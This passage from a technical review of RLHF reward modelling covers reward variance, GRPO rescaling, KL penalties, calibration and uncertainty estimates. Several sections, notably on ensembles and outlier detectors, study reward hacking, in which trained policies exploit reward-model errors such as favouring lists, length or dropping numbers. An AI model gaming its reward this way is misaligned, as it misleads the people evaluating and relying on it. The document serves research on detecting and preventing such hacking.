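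A random pair of the policy's outputs is therefore a poor test of what optimisation will exploit. Noise of this kind could produce a plateau like the one Wang and colleagues observed, but not a fall in the gold score.

Even the highest-scoring samples from the starting policy may not show which reward model errors the policy will learn to exploit during training. Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses per prompt from each starting policy and found that formatting earned no undeserved reward among the responses the reward models scored highest. When they trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen-based reward model, formatting accounted for none of the undeserved reward at step 100 but 35% of it by step 600.

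## Whether closely bunched scores slow learning or add noise

When a policy's responses to a prompt all get nearly the same score, the effect on training depends on whether the algorithm rescales the scores. An algorithm that uses the raw score differences makes small updates, so the policy learns slowly. GRPO rescales each group's scores to a standard spread, which keeps its updates large but enlarges the errors in the scores along with the real differences.

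### Why a small spread makes a small gradient

The policy gradient weights each response by its advantage, so if every score is close to the average, the gradient is small. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the rewards times a factor that depends only on the policy. This bound does not depend on how the scores rank the responses.

In the introduction's example about the sky, the less accurate reward model had 5,625 times the reward variance of the perfectly accurate one. If the policy gives each answer a quarter of the time, the less accurate model's gradient is therefore 75 times as long (the square root of 5,625). One update with the less accurate model raises the share of the correct answer A from 25% to 38%, while one with the perfectly accurate model raises it only to 25.2%.

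A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. Their Theorem 1 covers any language model that writes one token at a time, trained with exact gradients and very small steps. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by an amount γ is at least

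C / V^(1/3),

where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. An eightfold fall in V doubles this minimum time. The bound holds whether γ measures a gain in the proxy reward or in the true reward.

The constant is

C = min(1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))) / (8L²J²),

where β is the KL coefficient, L the maximum length of a response in tokens, and J the greatest sensitivity of the policy's outputs to its parameters during training. At L = 512, the factor 8L² alone exceeds two million. The theorem is therefore useful for how training time scales with variance and cannot forecast how long a particular run will take.

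The cube-root bound also understates the slowdown in simple cases. Without a KL penalty, dividing every score by ten divides the gradient by ten, so training with very small steps takes exactly ten times as long. The variance V falls by a factor of 100, but the bound rises by a factor of only 4.6. For a policy that stores one adjustable number per response, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound that grows as V^(−1/2), which matches the tenfold slowdown.

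### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Under Theorem 2, which applies to that simple policy, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training as slow as one likes and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes it fast. Razin and colleagues build the slow model by ranking all the responses correctly but squeezing their scores into a very narrow band. The fast model gives a single good response a score of 1 and all the others scores near 0, in the wrong order. Only pairs that include the good response can be ranked correctly, so with 1,000 possible responses the fast model's accuracy is at most 0.2%.

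Training time with the fast reward model can grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting policy writes the good response, so training is quick only if the policy already writes that response fairly often.

Closely bunched scores do not harm best-of-n sampling, because it uses only their order. A reward model that ranks every response correctly will pick the best of n, however close the scores are. The same model can therefore be excellent for selecting answers but poor for training a policy.

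Theorem 3 shows that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent response a score of 1 and every other response −1. For a policy that writes the excellent response 25% of the time, the reward variance is 0.75. For a policy that writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is 0.0004, and training barely starts. A reward model that gave the 1 to a different excellent response could work well for the second policy but poorly for the first, even if the two policies were equally good on average.

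Heavy training can turn one such policy into another, so a reward model that separated the starting policy's responses well may not separate the later ones. But Theorem 1 uses only the variance at the start of training, so it neither implies nor rules out the narrowing that Dou and colleagues measured during reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the theorem can be applied from any later point in training by treating that point as the start. With a penalty, it can't be directly applied this way, because it assumes that training starts from the penalty's reference policy.

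### Reward variance and learning speed in Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the open language model Pythia-2.8B, using the open reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on about 33,000 prompts each. Pythia wrote the response pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the prompts, depending on the proxy model, and other sources supplied the rest. ArmoRM chose the preferred response in every pair.

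A sixth reward model multiplies ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which keeps the order of the responses to each prompt. To put all the reward models on a common scale, each one's scores were divided by their standard deviation across 5,000 responses from Pythia to 500 prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
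|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained Pythia for three passes over about 8,300 prompts with the leave-one-out algorithm described in the introduction. After half a pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on Pythia's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the gain in gold reward. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in gold reward, at 0.94.

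The compressed reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. Early in training, some proxies raised the gold reward faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the proxies' inaccuracy made the gold reward level off sooner.

These correlations come from only six or seven reward models, one of them artificial, and they are weaker in other set-ups. With a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.41. It was 0.26 when the researchers first fine-tuned Pythia on the data used to train the reward models. Variance predicted the gain in the training reward better than the gain in gold reward, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.66 in the same two set-ups.

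The compressed reward model is also a special case, because it removes nearly all the signal on half the prompts and leaves the other half almost untouched. Dividing the scores by 1,000 changes the optimal policy as much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 50, as calculated in the section on the best answers. The policy could hardly have improved on the compressed prompts however long it trained, except through what it learned from the others. The experiment therefore combines slow learning with an optimal policy that is much closer to the starting policy. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other compression factors, shares of prompts and KL coefficients.

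### What the same table implies for unfamiliar outputs

The first five rows are also evidence on flattening. The reward model that had never seen Pythia's responses in training had half the reward variance of the one trained only on them. A narrowing of the policy could explain the Fudan measurements, but it cannot explain this difference, because all the reward models scored the same policy.

The experiment with the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model supports the link with unfamiliarity. Fine-tuning had made the policy's responses more like the rest of the reward models' training data, and reward variance no longer fell steadily as that data included fewer of the policy's own pairs. The variance was 0.755 when the reward model was trained only on those pairs and 0.746 when it was trained on none of them. Accuracy on the policy's responses still dropped from 70% to 57%, so a reward model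 can get worse at ranking a policy's responses without scoring them closer together.

It is less clear whether the lower variance in the table counts as flattening. ArmoRM, the gold reward, had a variance of only 0.256, so even the reward model with 0.314 spread the responses more widely. The table also puts scores on a common scale by dividing them by their standard deviation across all prompts, which makes the variance roughly the share of total variation that lies within prompts. Pairwise training hardly constrains each prompt's average score, so a low variance may reflect large differences between prompts instead of small differences between responses.

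High reward variance does not guarantee a good reward model either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher gold reward. The best reward model differed between policies, as Theorem 3 suggests can happen.

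### Rescaling changes slow learning into noisy learning

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores.

| Scores | Score minus group mean | Divided by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

If the scores are exact, GRPO works as well with the second row as with the first. But if each score also contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors reverse any given pair of neighbours in the second row 24% of the time. They almost never change the order in the first row, where neighbouring responses are a full point apart.

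Dividing by the standard deviation gives the unreliable group as much influence as the reliable one, though it does not worsen the ranking within either group. In a batch with one group of each kind, errors make up about 1.6% of the total squared advantages before the division and 23% after it.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model each score as a true value f plus an error with variance τ², so the variance of a group's scores is about Var(f) + τ². Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes every group contribute one unit of variance to the update, even if most of it is error. They conclude that this division helps when scores are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together.

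Adam, the optimiser that Razin and colleagues used, also rescales updates. It divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradients, so if scores shrink equally on every prompt, Adam largely restores the size of the steps. This is probably one reason why multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change the trends in their preliminary tests. Another reason they give is that a gradient estimated from a few responses may be mostly noise when the reward variance is low, and scaling up the rewards scales up that noise. But if scores bunch together on only some prompts, those prompts lose influence over the policy, and Adam does not restore it.

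### Training without the division

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, with eight responses per prompt. The reward came from Athene-RM-8B, an open model whose scores can take any value. In two variants, they multiplied this score by how much a response differed from the others in its group, either in wording or in meaning. GPT-4o judged the trained policies on AlpacaEval and the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in per cent.

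| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Arena-Hard, with division | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Five of the six comparisons favour training without the division. The exception is a drop of 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, which is within the margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. Responses also became more varied. With the plain quality reward, the number of distinct answers on a test of variety rose from 2.08 to 2.28.

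This is good evidence that the division hurt training with this reward model, but weaker evidence that it did so by magnifying errors, because removing the division also changes the size of the reward signal relative to the KL penalty.

Li and colleagues report that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference in mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. They attribute this to the absence of noise. Another reason is that right-or-wrong rewards limit how much the standard deviation can vary. For eight answers that are not all right or all wrong, it must lie between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division changes one group's weight relative to another's by at most about half. The scores of a learned reward model can differ far more in spread from prompt to prompt.

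### Exactly equal scores

A group whose scores tie exactly gives the policy no reward-driven update, but under GRPO even a tiny difference in scores can produce a large advantage. Suppose three responses score 0.500 and the fourth scores 0.501. The fourth response's advantage is 0.00075 before dividing by the group's standard deviation and 1.73 after, larger than that of the best response in the widely spaced group above. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.001 means that a rater would prefer the fourth response to any one of the others only 50.025% of the time. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this substantially reduces the advantage only if the standard deviation is not much larger than the constant.

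Equal scores give zero advantages only when the baseline is the group's average score. PPO normally uses a second network's prediction of the reward as the baseline. If that network predicts 0.6 and every response scores 0.5, all the advantages are negative, and the update makes each sampled response less likely even though none is worse than the others.

Leaving aside learned baselines and the KL penalty, the consequences of bunching are as follows.

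| Change in the scores | Update without division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences and errors shrink together | Smaller, so learning is slower | Unchanged |
| Real differences shrink, errors do not | Smaller and less reliable | Full size and less reliable |
| All scores become equal | None | None |

The middle row is the most relevant to unfamiliar outputs, where the reward model may still respond to cues such as length.

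### Evidence on noise from agent training

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured how low reward variance affects updates when language models learn to act over several steps. The tasks included mathematics problems and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The rewards came from the tasks themselves, so the results are evidence about training algorithms, not reward models.

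The researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. For each group, they measured the gradient from the reward separately from the gradient from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its output varied. The reward gradient grew with reward variance, while the gradient from the other two terms was about the same in all six groups.

Wang and colleagues describe the reward gradient at the lowest variance inconsistently, in one place as nearly vanishing and in another as substantial but carrying almost no useful signal. Both are possible in principle, because plain advantages vanish as scores converge, but a learned baseline or GRPO's division by the standard deviation can keep the gradient large.

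In a more direct test on Sokoban, they ranked the prompts by reward variance at every step and trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on a different quarter of the ranking. The copies trained on the two highest-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, while those trained on the two lowest reached 10.7% and 11.0%. Training on all the prompts gave 12.9% in one comparison and 15.6% in another, so prompts with almost no variance may have hurt training more than they helped.

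Wang and colleagues therefore propose dropping low-variance prompts before each update. In one comparison this raised the success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 23.6%, although the policy learned from only 3.2 of every 8 prompts on average. Gains elsewhere were usually smaller, and on FrozenLake, a game of crossing slippery ice, the filter made GRPO worse. The FrozenLake prompts had similar reward variances, so variance gave little basis for choosing between them. The filter's advantage also disappeared when the researchers made 80% or more of the moves random, because the variance then came mostly from luck.

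They also derive an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimated from G responses:

√G × √(reward variance) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the reward for a given response. This limit is less informative than it looks. The reward variance already includes σ², so the limit never falls below √G, even if the reward is pure noise. But random noise averages out of the true gradient, so the same proof works with the variance of the noise-free reward in place of the total. The corrected limit does fall to zero as the real differences disappear. If these shrink tenfold while the noise stays the same, it takes 100 times as many responses per prompt to restore the limit to its former value.

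More sampling cannot correct a learned reward model's errors in this way, because the model gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors are not random noise. If it slightly overrates responses with bullet points, sampling more responses only estimates the push towards bullet points more precisely. Under GRPO, that push can be as strong as one based on a real difference in quality.

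### The KL penalty when the reward is weak

The KL penalty does not shrink when the scores bunch together, so it gains influence over the policy. It has no pull at the start, when the policy is still identical to the starting policy. For later stages, Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient of the whole objective is limited by the variance of

score − β · log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting policy).

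If every response gets the same score, the second term still varies once the policy has moved, so the gradient points back towards the starting policy.

Suppose the starting policy writes each of the four answers about the sky 25% of the time, and training has raised A to 70% and lowered the others to 10% each. At β = 0.05, this policy is stable only if A scores 0.097 above the others, since 0.05 × log 7 = 0.097. If flattening shrinks the lead to 0.05, the optimal share of A falls to 48%, so further training reverses some of the policy's progress rather than just slowing it.

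The KL penalty can also protect the policy. If scores flatten only on unfamiliar outputs, the penalty draws the policy back towards responses that the reward model can still distinguish. GRPO in its usual form, with the KL penalty as a separate term, weakens this protection. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores keeps the reward's part of the update at full size, so nearly meaningless score differences can still push the policy further from its starting point.

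When the scores tie exactly, only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still update the policy. Wang and colleagues argue that such updates teach agents to write reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the problem, since neither term depends on which answers solve it. In their experiments, strengthening the KL penalty mainly kept the policy near its starting point, whereas filtering out more of the prompts whose scores varied little made the reasoning more specific to the problem and raised the success rate.

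## Whether a reward model can tell when an output is unfamiliar

Closely bunched scores would do less harm if the reward model also showed which scores are reliable. A training algorithm could then discount near-ties that arise because the responses are unfamiliar and accept those between equally good responses. An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, but the gap between two scores implies a probability that a rater will prefer one response to the other, and researchers can compare these probabilities with raters' actual choices.

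### Checking score gaps against raters' choices

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores 2 points above another should win σ(2) ≈ 88% of comparisons. A reward model is calibrated if responses with a 2-point lead do win about 88% of the time, and win rates match the predictions for other leads too. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort pairs into bins by predicted probability and find the difference between the average prediction and the observed win rate in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented pairs.

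| Score gap | Predicted wins | Observed wins | Difference | Share of pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 53% | 2 points | 40% | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 68% | 5 points | 30% | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 78% | 10 points | 20% | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 10% | 1.5 |

The expected calibration error is 5.8 percentage points, or 0.058. This reward model is overconfident, and more so as the gap widens.

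The table lists the higher-scoring response first. Preference datasets list the preferred response first, which would make the observed frequency 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates by researchers at ETH Zurich, therefore counts every pair in both orders. This way, a reward model that gives all responses the same score has no calibration error, because it always predicts 50% and the first response is the preferred one in half the ordered pairs.

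Partial flattening does raise calibration error, but by uneven amounts. In the example of the four answers about the sky, shrinking the scores to a tenth cut the implied preference for the correct answer over the wrong one from 95% to 57%. If raters still choose the correct answer 95% of the time, the error is 38 points. If the remaining gap is pure noise, the 57% prediction is right half the time and the error is only 7 points. Calibration error is therefore less sensitive to flattening that destroys the ranking, although this is worse for the policy than flattening that preserves it.

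The choice of bins also affects the measured error. Suppose a reward model predicts 60% where raters choose the response 70% of the time, and 90% where they choose it 80% of the time. Two separate bins would each show an error of 10 points, but a single bin holding equal numbers of both predictions would show none. For reasons like this, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on the Brier score and the log loss, which don't need bins.

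Even a constant prediction can be calibrated, so calibration doesn't guarantee that a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones. According to a survey by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, confidence measures with good overall calibration are often bad at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. *SWE-RM* (2025), which develops a reward model for software agents, therefore goes too far in arguing that calibration keeps systematic bias out of the policy's updates.

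### Equally good, or impossible to judge

A score gap near zero can mean that two responses are equally good or that the reward model cannot tell which is better. Suppose 1,000 pairs all have a gap of zero, so the model predicts a 50% chance that either response wins. Raters might be evenly split on every pair, or they might all agree on a winner in each pair that the model cannot identify. With one label per pair, the labels would fit the 50% prediction equally well in both cases. Ten raters per pair would distinguish the two cases, but the score gap alone cannot, because it is zero in both.

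A reward model's uncertainty about a response can come from disagreement among the people labeling the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or from a lack of similar examples in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty indicates that the response is unfamiliar. Developers can reduce it by collecting more similar examples, but aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data they collect.

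*RewardUQ* puts an interval around each score to represent uncertainty from missing data. The Bradley-Terry probability already accounts for noisy choices, so the interval covers only what the reward model has not learned. If two responses both score 1.0 with intervals of ±0.2, the gap between their scores lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the probability that a rater prefers the first is between 40% and 60%. With intervals of ±2, the probability is between 2% and 98%. The predicted probability is 50% in both cases, but only the narrower range supports treating the responses as equally good.

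Some methods predict a spread of scores that measures noise instead. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained output layers to predict several quantiles of the ratings a response would get. This can distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. Dorka states that the method models noise rather than missing knowledge. Its predicted spread for an unfamiliar response is an extrapolation, like the score. In the experiments by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, the predicted margin of error grew on unfamiliar inputs. But if the predicted margin also drifts towards a constant, it will approach the typical error on the training data, however unfamiliar the input.

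*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sizes intervals to cover a chosen share of held-out examples. The standard guarantee assumes that new responses resemble those examples, which stops being true as the policy changes. Reweighting the examples can correct for some shifts, but only if the examples include the kinds of input that appear later, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes.

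### Ensembles and the errors their members share

The most common way to estimate missing-data uncertainty is to train several reward models and compare their scores, with the standard deviation as the uncertainty estimate. All the models are trained to fit the same pairs, so their scores should be close on responses similar to those pairs, but training doesn't constrain them to be close elsewhere. An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single model.

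An early test showed that the members of an ensemble also need different pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

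The differences appeared when a reward model selected responses for their high scores. Reward models with the same pretraining also overrated those responses, while reward models with different pretraining scored them clearly lower. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Bai and colleagues' earlier comparison of two reward models may therefore have understated the problem, because both came from base models pretrained on the same data.

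Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how well the reward models agreed on the ranking of five new summaries per prompt as reinforcement learning progressed. Agreement fell, particularly under a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. Disagreement therefore increases as the policy changes, though part of the increase could have come from the summaries becoming more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

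The ensembles improved the results but did not prevent reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. When the largest reward models selected summaries by best-of-n, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of the errors of the models it judged. Evaluation with a judge not trained on those preferences showed more hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

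Some of the hacks worked on every member of the ensemble. Only about 8% of responses in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. An error that every member makes stays in their average score and causes no disagreement that would reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that the policy can reach responses far from the data where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

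Ensemble members can also appear to disagree only because each adds a different arbitrary constant to a prompt's scores. If one member gives two responses 2 and 1 and another gives them 12 and 11, the members agree exactly on the gap, but the standard deviation of each response's score is 7.1. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Comparing the members' score gaps instead of their scores also removes the constants.

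### Cheaper estimates

Most of the cost of an ensemble comes from running a whole language model for each member. Cheaper methods share most of that computation.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Cost of scoring one response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | Spread of their scores | One full pass per member |
| Adapters (small additions to each layer of a shared model) | Spread across adapters | One full pass per adapter, but only one large model to store |
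| Output heads (small networks on a shared model) | Spread across heads | One full pass |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the final state) | Spread across random masks | One full pass, with the last layer repeated |
| Bayesian last layer | A formula based on the training pairs | One full pass and a matrix multiplication |

In *RewardUQ*, the adapter ensemble has 8 members and the head ensemble has 20. The 20 heads together have about 7 million parameters if the language model's final state has 2,560 numbers. But the heads all take the same internal representation as input, so their scores cannot differ because of information it leaves out. That may be why adapters protected better than linear heads against reward hacking in an earlier comparison summarised by *UMM-RM* (2025).

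The dropout version uses the implicit reward from DPO, so it also needs the starting policy's probabilities.

The Bayesian last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the final state's features, z, and asks how precisely the training pairs determine the weights. Its uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + the sum of (z₊ − z₋)(z₊ − z₋)ᵀ over the training pairs.

Here z₊ and z₋ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are small. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the responses in each of 100 training pairs differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. The uncertainty is then 0.10 for a response with features (1, 0) and 1.00 for one with features (0, 1), because the data contain no information about the second feature.

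The scores of two responses can be much more uncertain than the difference between them, which determines their order. Responses with features (1, 1) and (0, 1) each have a score uncertainty of about 1, because both contain the unfamiliar second feature. That feature contributes equally to both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the uncertainty of the difference is only 0.10. This would happen, for example, if both responses were in an unfamiliar language but one was much clearer. Because the policy update depends on the difference, the uncertainty of the difference is more relevant than the uncertainty of each score.

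### How the cheap methods compare

*RewardUQ* tested the four methods that need less compute on Qwen3 models of various sizes and on a family of reward models already built from Qwen3. It used three training datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and evaluated the results on RewardBench.

The researchers count a ranking as confident if the two responses' score intervals do not overlap. Let T and F be the shares of right and wrong rankings, and CT and CF the shares that are confidently right and confidently wrong. The main metric is

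ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

A reward model that is right on 80% of pairs and confident about all of them gets a ranking score of 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.40. An equally accurate model that is confidently right on only 50% of all pairs and confidently wrong on 5% gets 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.46. If a model's intervals are so wide that it ranks no pairs confidently, its score is zero.

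The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but trailed the output heads on UltraFeedback, one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian last layer and the output heads both leave the underlying language model unchanged, and both did much better when that model was already a reward model. On ordinary Qwen3 models, they did worse than adapters and dropout. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

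All four methods were reasonably calibrated, with errors generally below 0.1. The ranking depends partly on the chosen interval width, which was two standard deviations on each side for heads and dropout but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian layer. More importantly, the researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, and RewardBench responses come from other models, so the comparison shows which uncertainty estimates flag mistakes on a fixed benchmark but not which ones increase as a policy moves away from the data.

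### If every member flattens

An ensemble of reward models can detect unfamiliar responses only if its members extrapolate differently. Suppose five reward models score the correct answer above the wrong one by 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.6 points. The average lead is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.45. If unfamiliarity shrinks every lead to a tenth of its size, the average becomes 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.045. The smaller leads would then look more reliable under a standard-deviation threshold chosen on familiar responses. Dividing the standard deviation by the average lead does not help, because the ratio is 0.15 in both cases.

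The ensemble members' scores might still differ, because each member could settle at a different constant. But those constants are arbitrary, so differences between them don't reflect response quality. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues recommend pulls the constants towards zero, which also shrinks the last visible disagreement between members. A properly centred ensemble would then show the least uncertainty on outputs where its scores are least informative.

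The Bayesian layer has the same weakness if the features shrink, as they did in the networks that Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied. In the example with two features, an unfamiliar response whose features had shrunk to (0, 0.05) would have an uncertainty of 0.05, half that of a familiar one. The rescaling in most language models makes such shrinkage less likely.

The falling agreement in *Helping or Herding?* shows that the ensemble members do not all extrapolate alike. But rank agreement doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, so those gaps could have shrunk at the same time. To find out, researchers would need to track the spread of each member's score gaps as well as how often the members agree on the order.

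### Distance in the reward model's internal features

Another way to measure unfamiliarity, without using the scores, is to compare a response's internal features with those of known responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) first train the reward model with an information bottleneck. One part of the network compresses each response into a short list of numbers with random noise added, and another part computes the score from that list. The loss penalizes incorrect rankings and the amount of information the list retains, which should remove details irrelevant to people's preferences.

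Their detector then works as follows.

1. Compute the compressed features of many responses from the starting policy, and find their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each new response with features s, compute the Mahalanobis distance √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)), which measures distance relative to how much the known responses vary in each direction.
3. Flag the response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among normally distributed features.
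4. Report the share of flagged responses as a measure of how serious reward hacking has become.

Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 3 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 3, which is just short of being flagged. A response 0.5 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 5 and is flagged. Ordinary straight-line distance would rank the first response as farther from the mean. Scoring takes one pass through the reward model and a small matrix calculation, but the reward model needs the special training.

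Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far outside the starting policy's responses, while normal responses from the trained policy mostly stayed among them. The share of flagged responses was low early in training and then rose sharply. Neither straight-line nor cosine distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking, so developers cannot simply add this outlier detector to an existing reward model.

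GPT-4 checked for known patterns, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the results provide little evidence about new kinds of hacks. The reference responses also come from the starting policy, not the reward model's training data, so the distance measures how far the policy has moved. A better kind of answer could trigger the flag as easily as a worse one.

Distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement do not always rise together. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies trained by DPO with a larger β produced responses that were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data but had higher ensemble uncertainty. Both trends held at every β tested. The paper measured cosine distance, which Miao and colleagues found uninformative in their feature space, so the conflict may be due more to that measure than to familiarity.

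If both measures worked as intended, they would distinguish cases that a score gap alone cannot.

| Score gap | Disagreement | Distance | Plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Small | The responses are about equally good |
| Small | Large | Large | Data are missing and the members extrapolate differently |
| Small | Small | Large | The scores may have flattened |
| Large | Small | Large | A sound ranking, or an error that all members share |

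The third row requires the features to stay unusual while the scores flatten. If the compressed features also drifted towards their average, unfamiliar responses would land near the centre of the known ones and look ordinary. In the hacked responses that Miao and colleagues examined, the features moved away from the average. These responses resemble the adversarial images in Kang, Setlur and colleagues' tests, whose features grew instead of shrinking. There is therefore good evidence that the detector can find exploited responses, but not that it can find responses whose scores have flattened.

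### Calibration while the policy changes

Training can greatly improve calibration on a benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7% for a language model used as a judge without special training, and 5.2% for its best trained reward model. These figures don't measure whether such an improvement lasts through reinforcement learning.

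A reward model's calibration may not last when the quantity it predicts depends on the policy. Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, often estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. That chance is lower when a weaker policy continues from the same point. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that uncalibrated process reward models consistently overestimate success, particularly for weaker policies. Several standard corrections also performed poorly on unfamiliar competition problems.

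The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* estimates the probability that a finished answer is correct, and correctness does not depend on who wrote the answer. The researchers averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted it with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. The adjustment lowered a raw 50% to 36% and a raw 90% to 85%, and it stayed fixed while the policy trained.

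The first judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074 over the 25,600 answers in each run, compared with 0.141 for the second. Both were built on the same language model, with the same prompt and the same kind of adjustment. The first had an output layer trained for making decisions, while the second's probability came directly from the model's next-word predictions.

Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the better-calibrated judge and to 75.5% with the other, and the gap between the two results is within the margin of error. Neither judge could help much on the 57% of groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. Some of the calibration error also probably had no effect on the policy. Both judges underestimated accuracy on average, one by 4 to 6 points and the other by 9 to 13,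 and the algorithm removes any underestimate shared by all the answers to a problem when it subtracts the group's mean.

The adjustment transferred less well to some other subjects. When the judge gave code more than a 90% chance of being correct, the code was correct only 74% of the time. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled examples reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

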